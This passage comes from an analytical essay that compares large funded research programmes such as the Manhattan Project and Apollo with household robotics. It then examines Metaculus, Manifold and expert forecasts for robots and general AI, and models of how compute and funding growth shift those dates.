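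| Land vehicle | No | Yes | Poorly | No |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | Poorly | No |

Measurement and division of labour don't distinguish successful programmes from failed ones very well. The Fifth Generation's engineers could measure how many logical steps their machines took each second, and that number rose impressively, but it had little to do with whether a machine could hold a conversation. Robot researchers also risk measuring the wrong thing when they judge a model by its prediction error.

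Of the three conditions, knowing the principle fits the record best, but it is also the easiest to redefine afterwards, and with so few cases a flexible definition can make almost any explanation fit. Physicists understood fusion in the sun before the Second World War and had built a hydrogen bomb by 1952. If this counts as knowing the principle, fusion power met all three conditions. If it doesn't, because nobody knew how to contain the plasma, then it is doubtful that the Manhattan Project met the condition either, because nobody in 1942 knew how to make a plutonium bomb explode properly.

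A firmer test is whether someone had already done a small version of the whole task before most of the money arrived. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, the month in which Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb. People had flown in space before Kennedy's speech, and biologists had read the complete DNA of several viruses before 1990. Doctors had cured some leukaemias by 1971, and the war on cancer did best against leukaemia. Fusion had no such precedent, because no experiment had produced more energy than it used. The Stanford Cart, a robot that Hans Moravec worked on in the 1970s, crossed a room full of chairs by itself in 1979, but it took about five hours and stopped to compute its next move after every metre or so.

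Household robots fall between Apollo and the land vehicle on this test. They have done the whole task on a small scale, folding laundry in homes they had never seen. But in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, robots failed most of the easiest improvised tasks and nearly all of the hardest. Robot builders have to make an unreliable skill reliable, whereas the Manhattan Project had to make more of a material that scientists could already produce in tiny amounts. Building more copies of a robot doesn't make it more reliable unless it learns from the copies' experience.

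Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a related set of rules in *Nature* in 2008. They argued that research solves a social problem most easily when the technology itself produces the desired effect, when people can agree on whether it worked, and when there is already a standard technical core to improve. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* summarises their main example, that research has done far more for childhood vaccination than for teaching children to read. A vaccine works much the same way in every child, while a teaching method depends on the teacher and the class. Factory robots also work under uniform conditions, since every station is alike, but conditions vary for home robots, as they do for teaching methods.

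A programme's success also depends on who has to buy the result. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, whereas private buyers have to want a new energy technology. Between 1975 and 1980 the United States spent about as much a year on energy research as it had on Apollo, but most people consider the results much less successful. Energy research also had several partly conflicting goals, and falling oil prices helped to end its largest project, a plan for synthetic fuels. A kitchen robot is more like a new energy technology than a NASA rocket in this respect, because it has to compete with a human cleaner, while NASA's rockets didn't have to be cheaper than an alternative.

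### What would have happened anyway

Famous programmes are a poor sample of well-funded ones. Politicians hold up the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models, but not failures such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Spectacular failures do get histories, but many programmes with middling results are forgotten. A wider list would help. AIP's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) describes a review of 30 large American projects that gave the first and latest cost estimates for each. It includes some little known outside physics, such as the B-Factory, a particle accelerator whose cost estimate had stayed at $293 million. But most of these were machines that physicists already knew how to design, and the 30 were themselves a selection.

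Funders also prefer fields that look ready to advance, so that readiness may explain part of these programmes' success. Azoulay and colleagues could correct for this in medical research, but nobody can make the same correction for Apollo.

No programme can be compared with an identical one that lacked the funding, so any estimate of how much sooner the money brought results is a guess. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the American one, with the help of stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Without the Manhattan Project it would probably have taken longer, so four years is a reasonable lower estimate of how much sooner American funding produced the bomb. For Apollo the figure might be more than fifty years, because nobody has landed people on the Moon since 1972, though part of the reason is that Apollo had already made the first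 landing. If it hadn't, another country might have paid for one since then.

Public money may have saved the least time on the human genome. In 1998 Celera announced that it would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million, and the public project then sped up its own schedule. Without the public project, a private company would probably still have produced a sequence within a few years of 2003. But this estimate isn't independent of the public project, because Celera used the project's data and its machines came from a supplier that also sold to the public laboratories.

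Money spent on AI is also unavailable for other research. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland's book, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if the agency had supported networking instead. The example is a weaker argument for small budgets than it looks, because Berners-Lee drew a salary at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the web ran on an internet that DARPA had started paying for in the 1960s.

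## What forecasts assume about spending

None of these programmes gives a date for a kitchen robot. Forecasters do publish dates for robots, but each date depends on a guess, usually unstated, about how much companies will keep spending.

### Dates for robots

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has questions about many physical skills. Each date in the table is a median, so the users' combined forecast puts half the probability before it and half after.

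| Milestone | Forecast | Forecasters | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | 219 | October 2025 |
| Commercial robots assemble IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 | October 2026 |
| Commercial robots build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 | October 2026 |
| A robot under $20,000 learns new tasks from video | 74% before 2030 | 112 | July 2026 |
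| A reliable, general household robot exists | August 2032 | 53 | October 2025 |
| General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | October 2026 |
| A robot on public sale changes a nappy safely | July 2041 | 18 | October 2025 |

Most of these groups are small, so a few new users can move a median by months. The uncertainty is also wide, with the middle half of the probability for the household robot running from April 2029 to June 2038. The most recent changes have been towards earlier dates. The median for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030 in June 2026 and had moved six months earlier by October. The probability for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* rose from 45% to 74% in nine months.

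Forecasts of sales give later dates than forecasts of a first working machine. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that places household humanoids in the 2040s. It also cites a projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories will have 72% of all installed humanoids in 2027. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee gives less than a 10% chance within 20 years to a much harder goal, AI that runs its own mines, factories and robots without any human labour.

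### Two definitions of general AI

Two Metaculus questions allow a rough comparison between forecasts for software and for robots. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system (about 1,800 forecasters) and November 2030 for the first "general" one (about 1,900). In July the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, so both dates moved closer and the gap between them shrank from 50 months to 38.

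The weaker system has to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and, at least once, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticises the stronger definition for including robotics, which it says makes the forecast date a poor guide to when AI could do remote office work.

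The model car task could explain all 38 months of the gap if everything else were ready in 2027, or none of them if the harder conversation test also took until 2030. The gap could also understate how far robots lag, because the date for the weaker milestone may depend on when someone runs the required tests on software that could already pass them.

The furniture and computer questions suggest that the robot requirement doesn't explain the whole gap. Their medians fall 9 to 12 months before the date for general AI, although they require robots on sale rather than a single demonstration. But only a few dozen people answered them, and a model car has smaller parts than a bookcase. Assembling one model car, at any speed, is also weak evidence that a robot could load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

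Forecasts can be late even when the definition of general AI excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed specialists and people with strong forecasting records in April and May. It defined general AI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, twenty years after the Metaculus date for a definition that includes a robot. The choice of forecasters and the level of ability required clearly matter more here than the model-car task.

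### How earlier robot forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of when robots would be ready for use have been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Car companies missed their dates for driverless taxis by years. Rintamaki hoped for 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, but Nguyen and colleagues measured far less that autumn. Elon Musk said in 2024 that Tesla might sell its Optimus humanoid by the end of 2025. In October 2025, the median forecast of 161 Metaculus users was that Americans would be able to buy one in May 2029.

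There are exceptions. The designer of the robot challenges in Scientific American underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do, and Bank of America's forecast of humanoid production in 2025 was only slightly too high. Software forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI reports that forecasters overestimated 2025 results on one benchmark, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

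For robots that don't exist yet, the only evidence is how the forecasts change. A median normally moves a little later as time passes without the event, so the expected wait is a better measure than the date. In Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), the expected wait for a nappy-changing robot was 15 years and 8 months in October 2024 and 15 years and 9 months a year later. In Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?*, the median moved six months later over the ten months from December 2024 to October 2025, so the expected wait fell by about four months. The expected wait for general AI fell from nearly seven years in August 2025, when the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, to four years in October 2026.

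Traders on the prediction market Manifold became more pessimistic about household robots during 2025, a year when investment in them tripled. At the start of the year, traders in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 67% chance of such a robot before 2030. Eleven months later, they gave 49%. The shorter time remaining explains only part of this fall. If the robot had the same chance of arriving each year until 2030, eleven months without one would have lowered the forecast to about 59%.

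Rodney Brooks has scored his own predictions every year since 2018. For most robots he gives only the earliest year he thinks possible. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists these:

| Robot | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| Gets around almost any American home, as a laboratory demonstration | 2026 |
| Gives old people several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
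| Carries parcels from a van into a house, in regular use | 2028 |
| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 (and he hopes by 2040) |
| Gets around almost any American home, as an affordable product | 2035 |

In mid-2026 he declared both 2028 predictions correct eighteen months early, because he saw no real progress on either task. He said nobody had demonstrated a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of a real home. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects deployed robot hands to remain far less capable than human hands until at least 2036.

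Brooks's record is useful evidence against early dates, but his method can't show that he was too optimistic. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the robot arrives sooner, so forecasting "no earlier than 2100" for every robot would have scored just as well. He admits that he wrongly expected governments and other funders to pay for basic research on robots for old people, a large error that his scoring doesn't count. He now thinks such robots are much further away than 2028.

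### From dollars to capability

A typical model of AI timelines starts with an explicit assumption about a company's future budget, estimates how much compute it will buy, adds an allowance for better algorithms, and converts the total into a capability.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a simple version. Their capability measure, Y, is METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that an AI system completes half the time. They write

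Y = F(A·C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A measures how much more each operation achieves because of better algorithms. The second equation is the research production function again, with experiments as the research effort and 1 − β in place of φ.

If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate g, algorithms settle into growing at (λ/β)·g, because only then does their growth rate stop changing. If training compute also grows at g, and F is a power law with exponent γ, then

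growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, even though part of the progress comes from algorithms. Without new compute, researchers in the model eventually can't run enough experiments either.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, though the largest models did slightly worse than it predicted. The forecast needs this relationship to hold for the next decade, and two families are weak evidence that it will. The forecasting model also assumes that researchers' time never limits progress, so it rules out an explosion in which AI researchers improve software without more chips.

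The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a more detailed model that can produce such an explosion. It combines human programmers and AI agents into one supply of coding work, then estimates when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. Epoch AI's GATE model covers the whole economy and estimates from the amount of compute what share of all tasks AI can do.

None of the three has separate equations for robots. Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project forecast software work, while GATE puts folding a shirt and writing an invoice on the same scale. In a robot model, F would have to depend on robot data, physical trials and hardware as well as compute. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast factories could supply robots, but they assume the date when robots become capable.

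### If compute growth slows

Spending on compute may slow because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a laboratory has to wait at each level of investment:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
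| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors who want to see returns from one project before funding a bigger one also have to wait longer each time. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. That is nearly two tenfold increases from its 2025 level, but Epoch AI puts the delay at about five years, because each wait pushes back all the later ones. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI says the waits could lengthen only half as fast. A company in a hurry can also build faster than usual, as xAI did with its first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days.

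Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in compute would affect software, using OpenAI's own projections that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the work comes after the slowdown. If growth halved two years from now, a goal three years away would take four years, and one six years away would take ten.

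Both forecast dates for month-long tasks are now probably too late. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but in January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The estimated delay depends on the same assumption, so it is better read as an illustration.

The slowdown hasn't clearly arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the 2025 essay's figure for OpenAI. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. Leading laboratories can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025. But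 much of today's growth comes from orders that companies placed one or two years ago, so if investors changed their minds, the effect would take that long to appear in these figures.

### Would robots slip less, or more?

A shortage of new chips alone should delay robots less than software. Robot builders use so little compute that their training runs could grow at the usual rate for about three years before matching the largest runs of 2025. The shortage would still affect robots indirectly, because their builders use video generators and planning from the large AI laboratories.

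A shortage of money is a bigger danger. Most robotics start-ups have little revenue and depend on investors to pay for operators, robots and repairs. Bain & Company puts funding for humanoid start-ups at $308 million in 2020 and $1.1 billion in 2024. Funding that has grown this quickly could fall again if losses on data centres made the same investors cautious. It wouldn't stop altogether, because Google, NVIDIA and Tesla can fund robots from other income and China's government supports its own industry.

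The research production function shows how much a forecast can depend on funding. Suppose a forecaster expects a household robot in six years, assuming research spending doubles every year. The table shows how long the wait would be if spending does not double every year.

| Research spending from now on | Wait at λ = 0.5 | Wait at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year, as the forecaster expects | 6 years | 6 years |
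| Doubles for two years, then stays level | 10.7 years | 7.8 years |
| Stays at today's level | 20.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Halves at once and stays there | 28.6 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are long because, with spending doubling every year, most of the research would happen in the last few years. They would be shorter if much of the progress came from a general advance in AI, or if the forecaster had never expected such growth. Metaculus users do seem to expect heavy spending. In October 2026, 21 of them gave a 60% chance that a company or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. That sum is about eight times the projected investment in all robotics for 2026.

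Metaculus could test how much its robot dates depend on spending by asking forecasters for two dates, one if robotics funding keeps rising and one if it halves in 2027. The difference between them would be a direct forecast of T₀ − T₁, the number of years the extra money saves.
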